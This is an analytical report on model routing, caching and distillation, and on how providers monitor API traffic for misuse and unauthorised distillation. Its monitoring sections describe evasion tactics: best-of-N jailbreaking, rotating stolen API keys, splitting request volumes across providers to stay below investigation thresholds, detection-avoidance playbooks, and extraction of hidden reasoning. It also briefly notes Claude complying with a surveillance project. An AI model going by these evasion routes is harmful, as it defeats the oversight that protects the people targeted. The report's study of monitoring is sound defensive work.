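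Users objected within days. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that many missed the older models GPT-5 had replaced, and that developers complained of worse results. OpenAI fixed faults in the router, raised usage limits and brought GPT-4o back for paying users. It also added Auto, Fast and Thinking modes, and let users see which model had written an answer by hovering over the Regenerate button.

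The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reports that some users suspected the router of steering expensive requests to cheaper models. OpenAI's description of the router doesn't mention cost, but OpenAI could still save money by setting a high threshold for using the reasoning model.

A router can also raise the provider's costs, because it gives the reasoning model to people who would never have selected it. In December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically sending users of its free plan and low-priced Go plan to the reasoning model. GPT-5.2 Instant then answered their questions by default, however hard they were, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*.

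Paying users got more control over time. By June 2026, they could turn automatic switching on or off, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* explains. In August, OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* announced a slider that sets how much the model thinks before it answers. By October, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, the Instant setting on the Plus and Pro plans no longer switched to more thinking for hard questions, even if the user typed "think harder".

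The user's plan largely determines which model answers. According to the November version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, free and Go users get GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family, even when they ask for more thinking. Plus users get a larger model with two levels of extra thinking, and more expensive plans add GPT-6 Pro. When OpenAI moved free users to Luna, The Decoder objected in *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* that they no longer had any access to frontier reasoning models. OpenAI replied that Luna was still better than free users' previous default.

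ChatGPT still switches models automatically in some cases. It moves subscribers on the $200 Pro plan to GPT-5.6 Thinking when they use up the week's allowance of GPT-6 Pro. It also moves anyone who selects "Latest" to each new model as OpenAI releases it, while people who selected GPT-5.6 by name keep it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* warns that ChatGPT can add reasoning on its own while Instant is selected, which may use up the customer's reasoning allowance. A setting controls whether ChatGPT adds reasoning this way.

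Even a fixed model name doesn't guarantee a fixed amount of computing. In January 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company shortened the thinking time of two GPT-5.2 settings because users preferred faster replies. It accidentally shortened the Extended setting too, and didn't restore it for more than three weeks, until February 4.

### Rerouting for safety

Providers also switch models for safety. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) attributes the choice to the company's tests, in which reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley,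 the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch was temporary and decided message by message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI began sending conversations involving distress to the fast GPT-5 Instant instead of the reasoning model, because it had trained Instant to handle them as well. Users who had picked a reasoning model were not switched. It is unclear how far the practice continues. In October 2026 OpenAI still told users that ChatGPT could "switch automatically for safety", without saying what triggered a switch, and in November it removed the sentence.

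Requests that might help an attacker usually go to a weaker model instead, because it can do less damage. Anthropic documents this in the most detail. Its classifiers check every request to its stronger models and everything those models read, including files and search results. The table combines Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, and applies to Claude's apps.

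| Model the user chose | Type of request | Model that answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 or 5.1 | Offensive cybersecurity, such as building malware | Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5 or 5.1 | Biology with possible harmful uses, such as virology | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | The same kind of biology, or certain work on developing frontier models | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 or 5.5 | Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5 or 5.5 | Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning | None, because Anthropic blocks the request |

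The user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. The conversation then stays on the replacement model until the user switches back. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation instead.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it limited the model's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier models without telling the user. It apologised in June 2026 after an outcry and promised to make the safeguard visible (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*). While the safeguard was hidden, a researcher could have recorded a deliberately weakened answer as the best that Fable 5 could do.

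Rerouting also affects harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" and getting an answer from a weaker model. Anthropic had chosen to block almost all biology questions at launch so that it could release Fable 5 before its classifier was precise. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related rerouting by about 85 percent in the company's testing.

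A deployer that calls Claude directly gets automatic switching between models only if it sets this up. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a classifier declines a request, the deployer receives a normal response marked as a refusal, often with no text. If the deployer doesn't check for this, a customer whose harmless question sets off a classifier may see a blank reply. The deployer can let Anthropic choose a replacement model or name up to three itself. After a switch, Anthropic may send further requests in that conversation straight to the replacement for about an hour.

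The response includes the name of the model that wrote it, but the shop decides whether to tell the customer. The shop should log that name for every answer and run its safety tests on each possible replacement. This is easier if the shop specifies the replacements itself, because Anthropic can change the ones it recommends.

OpenAI's handling of high-risk requests varies by product. In February 2026, a user of Codex, its coding tool, reported log entries showing that GPT-5.2 had answered requests meant for GPT-5.3-Codex (*GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?*, 2026). *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that by the end of April, Codex sent suspicious cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.2 and displayed a notice.

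With GPT-5.6, OpenAI replaced this with an extra safety check on some cybersecurity and biology requests. The user can wait for the check or retry with Luna, and OpenAI promises not to use this check to switch models silently. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, developers can get errors and temporarily lose access when their traffic to certain models looks suspicious. If a deployer doesn't give each user a separate identifier, one user can cause the whole organisation to lose access.

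### Gateways that choose between providers

A provider's router picks among that company's own models, while a gateway can pick among models from many companies. The gateway OpenRouter offered 400 models and had 8 million users in May 2026, according to *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (Mills, 2026). In August, the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter for more than $8 billion.

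OpenRouter's automatic router lets customers set a preference between cost and quality on a scale from 0 to 10. The router picked Google's inexpensive Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite about a third of the time and OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.5 only about a tenth of the time, according to 潘's *当AI账单失控，模型路由器成为企业降本新宠*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn that draws on reporting by The Information. Another company, Not Diamond, supplies the router's technology, so OpenRouter's customers also rely on Not Diamond's judgement.

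These shares reflect users' requests and settings, so they don't show whether the router chose well. Shriyash Upadhyay, founder of the routing company Martian, warns in the same article that complex routers with impressive benchmark results don't always do as well in practice. He adds that the best model is hard to predict from a user's first message.

A gateway's pricing affects which model it would prefer to pick. Picking a cheap model earns it less if it takes a percentage of what customers spend, but more if it charges a fixed price per request and pays the provider itself. The deployer should find out which pricing the gateway uses.

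A scale for cost and quality also leaves out safety. Mills notes that companies can tell a router which models and providers they trust, and the shop should use this option to exclude every model that hasn't passed the shop's tests.

### Checking that a seller delivers the model it names

A customer who pays for a particular model may get a different one. Suppose the shop buys the large model through a reseller that secretly uses the small model for one in five requests. At the example's prices, the reseller would keep an extra $3,150 a month.

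An auditor can detect this by sending the same prompts to the seller and to a trusted copy of the model, then testing whether both sets of answers could plausibly come from the same source. The auditor can run the trusted copy on their own hardware if the model is open-weight, or use the original provider's service if it is a closed model sold by a reseller.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed such a test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). Its median detection rate for altered models was 77 percent, using an average of ten answers per prompt. They then tested 31 services that offered Meta's open-weight Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's original. A service may have compressed the model to run it more cheaply, or changed its settings, so a difference doesn't prove fraud.

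*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to detect model substitution and found that tests based only on the text of answers work poorly against compressed versions of the right model and sellers who switch models on only some requests. The probabilities of individual tokens are better evidence, but many services don't return them. The paper also discusses secure hardware that can certify which model is running, but this would need the seller's cooperation.

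Partial substitution is hard to detect because it makes only a small difference to accuracy. Suppose the large model is right 90 percent of the time and the small one 80 percent, and the auditor accepts the same risks of error as in the shop's own quality test. If the seller always uses the small model, the auditor can detect it with about 155 requests to each source. If the seller uses the small model for one request in five, the difference in accuracy falls to two percentage points, and the auditor needs 3,020 requests, the same number as the shop did.

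### What companies report saving

Several companies published savings from routing in 2026. The figures come from the companies themselves, some of which sell routers.

| Result | Who supplied it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 56% lower cost | An AT&T vice president | Coding and some other advanced tasks |
| 97% lower computing cost | Palantir, which sells the router | One case |
| 60% fewer tokens than a year earlier | McCarthy Building, a customer of Palantir | One quarter at one construction company |
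| 35% lower cost at the same score as Fable 5 | Cognition, which developed the router | One coding benchmark |

AT&T's figure is the most informative, because it comes from a buyer and includes a measure of quality. Mark Austin, who oversees the AI that AT&T's employees use, told The Information that quality fell by only 2 percent, according to PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* (2026). But "up to 56 percent" is the best result, and what a 2 percent fall means depends on how AT&T measured quality. At the shop, a fall of two percentage points in correct answers would cancel nearly all of the cascade's saving.

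AT&T used routers from LiteLLM that estimate how complex a task is. Open-weight models now handle 40 percent of AT&T employees' queries, and the company wants to raise this to between 60 and 70 percent. In Kumar and Saminathan's test, LiteLLM's default settings sent every task to the cheap model, so a company that installs the same software shouldn't expect AT&T's results without configuring it.

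Palantir got its 97 percent saving by moving a task from GPT-5.1 to the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano. This mostly shows the gap between the two models' prices and how much a company can save if it was using far too large a model. Routing may account for only part of McCarthy Building's result, because Palantir's tool also rewrites prompts and prevents duplicate requests. A cut in token use also lowers the bill by the same percentage only if the mix of models stays the same.

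Mills reports that in August 2026 the five most popular models in OpenRouter's public ranking were all open, while OpenAI and Google each had one model in the top ten and Anthropic had none. The ranking covers only OpenRouter's customers, so it can't show how the whole market is divided. People who want to compare or combine many models have the most reason to use a gateway. The data excludes companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. It also excludes companies that run open-weight models on their own machines, so the ranking could also understate how much people use such models.

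Popularity is also a poor measure of revenue. At the list prices given earlier, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash would have to process about 27 times as many input tokens as Claude Fable 5.2, and about 33 times as many output tokens, to earn as much.

### Does routing weaken the frontier providers?

Mills argues that routing turns frontier providers' models into "interchangeable commodities", which could reduce the providers' profit margins. A deployer that has built everything around one model has little leverage over its price, because switching means adjusting prompts and repeating tests. Once its router uses several tested models, the deployer can move work between them by changing a setting. Providers then have to compete for each type of request, and whoever controls the router can press them for lower prices.

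With the cascade, the large model's provider receives $5,250 a month from the shop instead of $17,500. The small model's provider, which may be a different company, receives $1,750.

Recent prices fit this argument. According to Mills, the average cost of a token fell sharply after mid-May 2026 because frontier providers cut prices to win back customers. The average would also fall if customers moved to cheaper models, so it can overstate how much any one model's price fell. Not all prices have fallen; Google doubled its price for Gemini 4 Argon.

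The frontier providers also compete for the cheap requests. Anthropic sells Haiku, OpenAI sells Luna, and by 潘's account OpenRouter's automatic router most readily picked a Google model. A provider can keep a customer who moves to a smaller model, but it earns much less. In Palantir's 97 percent case, both models were OpenAI's, so OpenAI kept the task but lost nearly all of the income from it.

The strongest evidence against the argument is the work that remains with the large models, because a company can't threaten to route a task elsewhere if it needs the best model available. In the shop's cascade, the large model answers only 30 percent of requests but accounts for 75 percent of spending. AT&T's target would leave 30 to 40 percent of queries with closed models. Akshay Krishnaswamy, Palantir's chief architect, told Mills that companies want the option of using models specific to them,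 but that this doesn't mean giving up commercial ones.

Technical barriers also make it harder to switch between models, even when 400 are on offer. A conversation that moves to another model loses its prefix cache and may lose the reasoning behind earlier answers. For example, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 is the only other model that can read the stored reasoning of Anthropic's Fable 5.1, and Anthropic's service drops that reasoning if the conversation moves to any model besides these two.

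Any bargaining power that the providers lose may go to deployers more than to gateways. Mills took under 30 seconds to start using a DeepSeek model through TrustedRouter, a smaller rival of OpenRouter. If customers can change gateways that easily, a gateway can't charge much more than its competitors. A deployer that runs its own router doesn't depend on a gateway. Stripe's price for OpenRouter suggests that Stripe expects customers to stay, perhaps because companies that have set up billing and access rules with one gateway have little reason to move.

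### Cheaper calls and total spending

Lower prices reduce total spending only if use grows more slowly than prices fall. If the cost of a task falls by a fraction s, the company's bill returns to its old level once the number of tasks has grown by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

The factor is about 2.3 for AT&T's 56 percent and 2.5 for the shop's move from prefix caching alone to the cascade. The shop probably won't reach 2.5, because the number of questions depends on how many customers it has. Employees who use coding agents don't have that limit. They can give an agent longer tasks or run several at once, so a lower price may lead them to use agents far more.

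AT&T seems to expect such growth, since it wants to keep its spending on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models flat while moving a larger share of queries to open-weight ones. If the cost per query to a closed model stays the same, raising the open-weight share from 40 percent to between 60 and 70 percent would let total queries grow by 50 to 100 percent without more spending on closed models.

The other evidence on total spending is mostly statements from executives. 潘 reports that companies' AI costs were still rising in mid-2026 as employees used advanced models more. Ali Ghodsi, the CEO of the data company Databricks, which sells a gateway, said that many companies were using up their budgets too fast. By September, according to The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control*, speakers at a conference were more positive, saying that cheaper models were helping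 business customers control costs while getting as much or more out of AI. These accounts suggest that much of the saving has gone into greater use, but they don't establish whether companies as a whole now spend less.

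## What can still be monitored when calls are avoided

When the shop avoids a call, no provider checks it for misuse. How much oversight this removes depends on what providers do with the calls they receive and whether the shop does its own checks.

### How providers look for misuse

Providers monitor calls in two ways. Filters check each request and answer separately, usually while the user waits. Other systems look for patterns across many requests, which is possible only if someone stores the requests for a while.

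Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives best-of-N jailbreaking as an example of an attack that can be detected only as a pattern across requests. The attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a harmful request, hoping that one will work. If each variation had a 1 percent chance of success, there would be a 95 percent chance that at least one of 300 would work. A filter that checks only the successful request can't take the other 299 into account.

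Patterns can also reveal a stolen API key, the code that identifies the shop's account to the provider. A thief can use the key to write malware at the shop's expense, and the provider may notice that the shoe shop's requests have changed. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes such thefts as difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

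When an automated system flags something, a person may read it. At Anthropic, only a small group of approved reviewers can open the conversations it retains from its strongest models, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, the company may email customers of its developer service about their use, impose temporary limits, suspend them or, for serious violations, close their accounts. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which it had found through automated safeguards and human investigation.

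### How long providers keep requests

The table gives the default rules for business customers in late 2026, except for Google's developer service, where the figure dates from February. It draws on OpenAI's and Google Cloud's documentation, Anthropic's *Covered Models* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*

| Service | What the provider keeps | How long | Main exception |
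|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models | Prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Approved customers can have them left out of the logs |
| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models | Prompts and answers | At least 30 days | Zero retention for some eligible customers |
| Anthropic's other models | Prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Zero retention by agreement |
| Gemini, through Google's developer service | Prompts, context and answers | 55 days | None listed |
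| Most Gemini models, through Google Cloud | Prompts, if a filter detects suspicious activity | Up to 90 days | Customers with a master agreement |
| Fable models and recent GPT models, through Google Cloud | All prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Zero retention, if the model's provider approves |

Providers keep flagged material longer than unflagged material. Anthropic keeps flagged conversations for up to two years and the filter's scores for up to seven. Its documents differ on the retention of unflagged conversations with models other than Fable and Mythos. According to one, *API and data retention*, Anthropic doesn't retain them by default.

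Under zero data retention, the provider checks a request, answers it and then discards it, with some exceptions. Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, and OpenAI keeps images that its filter flags as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models, after written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks.

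Without retained requests, a provider can't look for patterns across them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that its existing checks for customers with zero data retention assessed each interaction individually. OpenAI and Anthropic have since developed a compromise in which the provider's software searches for patterns in requests kept in storage the customer controls. In OpenAI's version, OpenAI learns the category and severity of an alert but not the content. In Anthropic's, alerts go to the customer and no Anthropic employee needs to read anything. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer then has to provide staff to handle the alerts.

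### A campaign spread across many workspaces

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an influence operation whose participants shared no account infrastructure and did not visibly coordinate. Anthropic linked them to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition movement in exile, and found that at least four worked for media outlets of its political wing.

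The operators used a shared platform of AI agents based on Claude. They had an agent read about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts, imitate his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know that an AI was involved. They also built profiles of people inside Iran, sorted by city, age, occupation and arrest history.

Some of these requests were suspicious in themselves, but others, such as drafting a news post in Persian or replying to a message in a certain style, are ordinary work for a chatbot. Each workspace had its own memory files of instructions, which listed banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection. Investigators connected the workspaces by finding the same playbook in all of them. If each workspace had sent its requests to a different provider, or to a model on its own server, Anthropic could not have compared them.

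In another case, a person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. His program always requested 15 headlines, 3 stories and 15 image prompts. Anthropic banned the accounts and built detectors for the operation's behaviour in case he returns under other names.

### Who sees what under each method

"Sees" in the table means that the organisation's systems receive the text, whether or not it keeps a copy.

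| Method | Who sees the prompt | Who sees the answer | Who can identify the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix caching | Shop and provider | Shop and provider | Shop, and the provider if the shop sends an identifier |
| Response cache, on a hit | Shop | Shop; the provider saw it once, when the model wrote it | Shop |
| Router with two providers | Shop; each provider sees its own share | Shop; each provider sees its own share | Shop, and a provider if the shop sends it an identifier |
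| Gateway | Shop, gateway and provider | Shop, gateway and provider | Shop, and the others only if the identifier is passed on |
| Student on the shop's server | Shop; the teacher's provider saw only the training prompts | Shop; the teacher's provider saw only the training answers | Shop |

Prefix caching doesn't limit monitoring, because the shop still sends the full prompt with every call. It also adds no readable record, since the provider caches the model's internal numbers. Anthropic deletes these promptly when the cache expires, and OpenAI keeps them for at most 24 hours.

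In a cascade, the small model's provider receives every request that the cache doesn't answer, and the large model's provider receives only those that are escalated. Suppose the shop buys its two models from different providers and a response cache answers a fifth of its million monthly requests. The small model's provider then receives 800,000 requests a month, and the large model's provider receives 240,000. If a student model later replaces the cascade, neither provider receives any. The teacher model's provider did handle 50,000 training requests earlier, and might have checked them for unauthorised distillation.

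A semantic cache can leave more records than the table shows. If the shop buys its vectors from OpenAI, OpenAI keeps every question in its abuse logs for up to 30 days by default, including questions the cache answers. The logs don't include the cache's stored answers.

### Does avoiding calls weaken oversight?

The argument that it does has three premises:

1. Provider monitoring catches misuse.
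2. Avoided calls escape that monitoring.
3. Nobody else watches them.

The first premise is true, but nobody outside the providers can tell how much misuse the monitoring misses. Anthropic describes operations that it found and chose because they were notable. It needed outside help with some of them, such as a Russian operation in the Central African Republic that it found through a research group's tip. In one Chinese surveillance case, Claude complied across many sessions without any intervention. Monitoring also covers some customers less fully, so a deployer with zero data retention and no pattern search loses little monitoring by avoiding calls.

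The second premise holds for both response caches and students, but they differ in what escapes monitoring. A response cache can only repeat existing answers, so it can't debug new malware or carry on a conversation with a victim, and most serious misuse still needs a model call. Its hits are mostly common questions whose original answers have usually been through a provider's filter. A semantic cache might even hinder best-of-N jailbreaking, because slight variations of a refused request would tend to match the stored refusal. But if one variation succeeded, the cache could serve the harmful answer to other users without involving any provider.

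A distilled student model answers new requests, including harmful ones, so distillation hides far more from the provider than caching does. Routing hides more than caching but less than distillation. If providers investigate accounts that send 200 similar prompts in a day, an attacker who sends 300 variations to one provider that day would be investigated, but an attacker who sends 150 to each of two providers would not.

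Fewer calls can also make some misuse easier to notice. Anthropic describes a hacktivist who rotated stolen API keys so that his requests blended in with those of the rightful owners. If a shop sent a million requests a month and a thief sent 20,000 more through its account, the thief's requests would make up about 2 percent of the traffic. If the shop sent only 80,000 because a student model handled the rest, the thief's share would be 20 percent.

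Whether the third premise holds depends on who is responsible for the misuse. When a customer misuses the shop's assistant, the shop is better placed than any provider to notice. It can connect the conversation with the customer's orders, refunds and earlier messages, whichever model answered them. A provider may receive only a stream of requests from one business account. Anthropic lets deployers supply profiles of their end customers but does not require it.

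A deployer's own logs don't protect against misuse by the deployer. In most of Anthropic's cases, the account holder was the person misusing the model. For example, a consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic could see the platform being built but could not see any of its use, because the finished platform ran on local models. It also kept working after Anthropic banned the account.

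A gateway could fill part of the gap, since it handles requests to several providers and could compare them. Such comparisons can be useful. Anthropic found a political campaign that was producing fake grassroots posts in Kenya after OpenAI shared a tip about activity on its own platform, though that exchange didn't need a gateway. A gateway that reads and stores everyone's requests is also a risk in itself. Anthropic reports that attackers have stolen API keys from services built on LiteLLM, and that one criminal reseller secretly sent its customers' requests to a model other than Claude while stealing their login details.

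Privacy is a reason to accept some loss of central monitoring. Most of the shop's customers ask about parcels and refunds, and a provider's logs of those conversations contain addresses and sometimes health problems. An innocent conversation flagged by mistake can stay on file for two years. The pattern searches in customer-controlled storage reduce the conflict between privacy and monitoring, but they cover only calls to the provider's own models, so they can't restore monitoring for a student model or a response cache.

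An honest deployer such as the shop can avoid calls without reducing oversight if it takes over the monitoring itself. But when a deployer intends harm, running a model on its own server removes the provider's main chance to intervene. Such a deployer doesn't need distillation to do this, because anyone can download an open-weight model.

### How well deployers monitor

Providers increasingly rely on deployers to monitor for abuse. OpenAI makes customers who opt out of its ordinary abuse logs responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies. Anthropic designed its customer-controlled monitoring with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important. Banks already have security teams that investigate alerts, but a small shop may have nobody whose job includes reading them.

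There is little evidence of how well deployers' monitoring works, and it is indirect. Anthropic reports that the hacktivist's campaign ran on stolen keys for a month, and that another group used a single stolen key for roughly three weeks. In both cases the owners could in principle have noticed requests they hadn't sent. It is unclear from the report whether they did, and Anthropic didn't stop the activity sooner either. Monitoring was slow in both cases, so they aren't evidence of how often deployers catch a thief on the first day.

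The providers' documents describe duties and tools, but give no figures for how many deployers read their logs, how quickly they act, or what share of misuse they find. A deployer can estimate the share it finds by planting test cases. If the shop inserts 50 simulated abusive conversations into a month's traffic and its staff find 20, its detection rate for that kind of abuse is roughly 40 percent.

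### What the shop should record

The shop needs one log that covers every answer. Providers' logging tools record only calls that reach the provider, so they miss answers from the shop's own cache or student. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes logs that belong to the developer and are separate from Google's abuse logs. They are on by default for projects created since October 26, 2026, and last 55 days unless the developer shortens the period. Anthropic can export records of calls to a monitoring service of the customer's choice.

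Each entry should include the time, a code for the customer and conversation, and the following details.

| Record | Example | What staff can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Small model, February release; instructions version 12 | Find every answer from a faulty version |
| Cache hit and its source | Entry 4107, similarity 0.93, written for request 61190 | Find the original answer and everyone who received it |
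| Routing reason | Not escalated: confidence 0.91, threshold 0.80 | Check whether the threshold let a mistake through |
| Safety flags | Filter version 7, no flag | Tell a filter that missed something from one that never ran |
| Corrections | Entry 4107 deleted on April 20 | Confirm that nobody can receive the answer again |

The text takes little space to store. The shop can store its 5,000 tokens of instructions once per version, which leaves 1,400 tokens per request. At four characters a token, a million requests a month take up about 5.6 gigabytes.

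These logs create the same privacy risk as a provider's. The shop can limit it by deleting conversation text after a few weeks and letting only a few employees link customer codes to names. It can keep the other fields longer. It should also log who reads the conversations, as Anthropic does. The shop must keep the record of how a cached answer was produced for as long as the answer stays in the cache, or it could send out text whose origin it can no longer trace.

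### Tracing a harmful answer

Suppose a customer writes on April 20 that the assistant recommended cleaning white canvas shoes with bleach and an ammonia cleaner. Mixed together, these give off a toxic gas, and the customer needed medical treatment. The shop's staff use the log as follows:

1. They look up the conversation and find that no model ran. The response cache returned entry 4107.
2. They open the entry's source. The small model wrote the answer on March 3 for a customer with yellowed soles. The cascade didn't escalate it, because the model's confidence was above the threshold, and the filter checked the answer without flagging it.
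3. They list every request that received entry 4107. It went to 37 customers, so they warn the other 36.
4. They search the cache for other answers that mention both products, find two more, delete all three entries and warn anyone who received the other two.
5. They block new answers that recommend the combination. Without this step, the small model could give the same advice to the next customer and the cache would store it again.
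6. They add the question to the tests for both models and for the filter, since high confidence and a clean filter result had both been wrong.

The small model's provider could have helped little. It received the question once, 48 days before the complaint, and under a 30-day rule it would have deleted the request by early April unless it had been flagged. The cache answered the later requests, so the provider never received them.

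Without the log, the staff might have asked the small model the customer's question directly. Models can answer the same question differently each time, so the staff could easily have got a safe reply, concluded that the customer had misremembered, and left the entry in the cache.

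## Unauthorised distillation and the providers' defences

Some of the accounts that providers monitor belong to companies that collect a frontier model's answers without permission and train a competing model on them. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, calls this adversarial distillation and notes that it often violates the teacher's terms of use. The training works the same way as the shop's would, but the provider hasn't agreed to it, and the company has often used false accounts to get access.

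Providers have responded with defences that also affect customers who aren't distilling. Whether these defences are justified depends on how much unauthorised distillation takes place and how much it helps the companies that do it.

### Campaigns in the providers' own traffic

The dispute became prominent when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting reasoning traces that OpenAI hides from users. Google also began hiding Gemini's traces, which some early research on reasoning had used, and Interconnects attributes this to fear of distillation.

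In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that run large networks of such accounts.

Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* describes another accusation, made against Alibaba in June and involving more than 25,000 accounts. In September, according to the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd, Anthropic reported campaigns by seven Chinese labs, including Xiaomi, and a much higher figure for Alibaba.

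| Accused company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before late February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Before late February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Before late February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba, June accusation | April 22 to June 5, 2026 | 28.8 million |
| Alibaba, September accusation | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |

The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so the figures may count some exchanges twice.

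A provider can see requests, accounts and payments. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, which is hard to explain as ordinary use.

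But a provider can't see what happens to the answers afterwards. Anthropic's figures don't show how many answers each company trained on, or how much its models improved. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign that began in early July 2026. The operators got OpenAI's models to reproduce protected reasoning, without breaking encryption or reaching stored conversations. OpenAI is careful to call this activity "consistent with" adversarial distillation.

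The volumes allow a rough guess at how useful the data could be. DeepSeek trained R1's small students on about 800,000 examples, so 150,000 exchanges could be a useful addition to such a project but not the bulk of it. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges far exceed the 400,000 answers that raised Thinking Machines' student to 60 percent on competition mathematics. But at an assumed 2,000 tokens each, they contain 26 billion tokens, less than 0.2 percent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. Distillation on this scale could strongly affect the later stages of training, when a model learns to reason and use tools, but it can't replace the initial training on general text.

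### What the US agencies allege

The US security and law enforcement agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The September advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It alleges that these companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, that the Chinese government was likely aware of this, and that distillation is "the core" of their strategy.

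The agencies may have intelligence that no provider has, but they justify the word "core" by citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That is good evidence of how much the companies wanted the data, but weaker evidence of how much their models depend on it.

The advisory's most specific claim is that DeepSeek distilled 12 named US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. This can be checked against release dates. The version names in *Extended thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, date Claude 3.7 to February 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4 to May 2025. A later edition of the page dates Claude Opus 4.1 to August 2025. The table compares these models and GPT-5 with DeepSeek's releases.

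| Date | DeepSeek's releases | Models on the agencies' list |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | V3 | |
| January 2025 | R1 | |
| February 2025 | | Claude 3.7 |
| March 2025 | Updated V3 | |
| May 2025 | Updated R1 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| August 2025 | V3.1 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 |

No Claude model on the list existed when DeepSeek first released V3 and R1, so none could have contributed to their quality. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, also on the list, are old enough to have done so. The Claude models could have contributed to later versions, but Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out after even the updated R1, and after the period described by the NSA, CISA and FBI, which ends in mid-2025. The claim could be true of V3.1 or its successors, but the agencies name only "R1 and V3". Elsewhere they describe R1 as released in early 2025, which suggests they mean the original version.

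The same problem affects the agencies' claim that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it excludes the cost of distilled data. The figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on the original V3, where DeepSeek said the figure left out earlier research and experiments. Of the listed models, only OpenAI's older ones could have supplied data for that version.

These timing errors make the advisory poor evidence for the popular claim that R1 surprised the world in January 2025 because DeepSeek had copied Claude. DeepSeek may still have distilled US models.

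### Chinese documents and China's reply

In November 2026 Reuters published a review of over 300 documents from China, including research papers, patents, job advertisements, company disclosures and government papers. Unlike traffic data, some of these describe the training itself. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, gives several examples:

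- Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.
- Alibaba researchers had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write non-Chinese training examples, which they refined and scored before using them to train smaller Qwen models.
- Researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents, to help train a smaller model to coordinate such teams.

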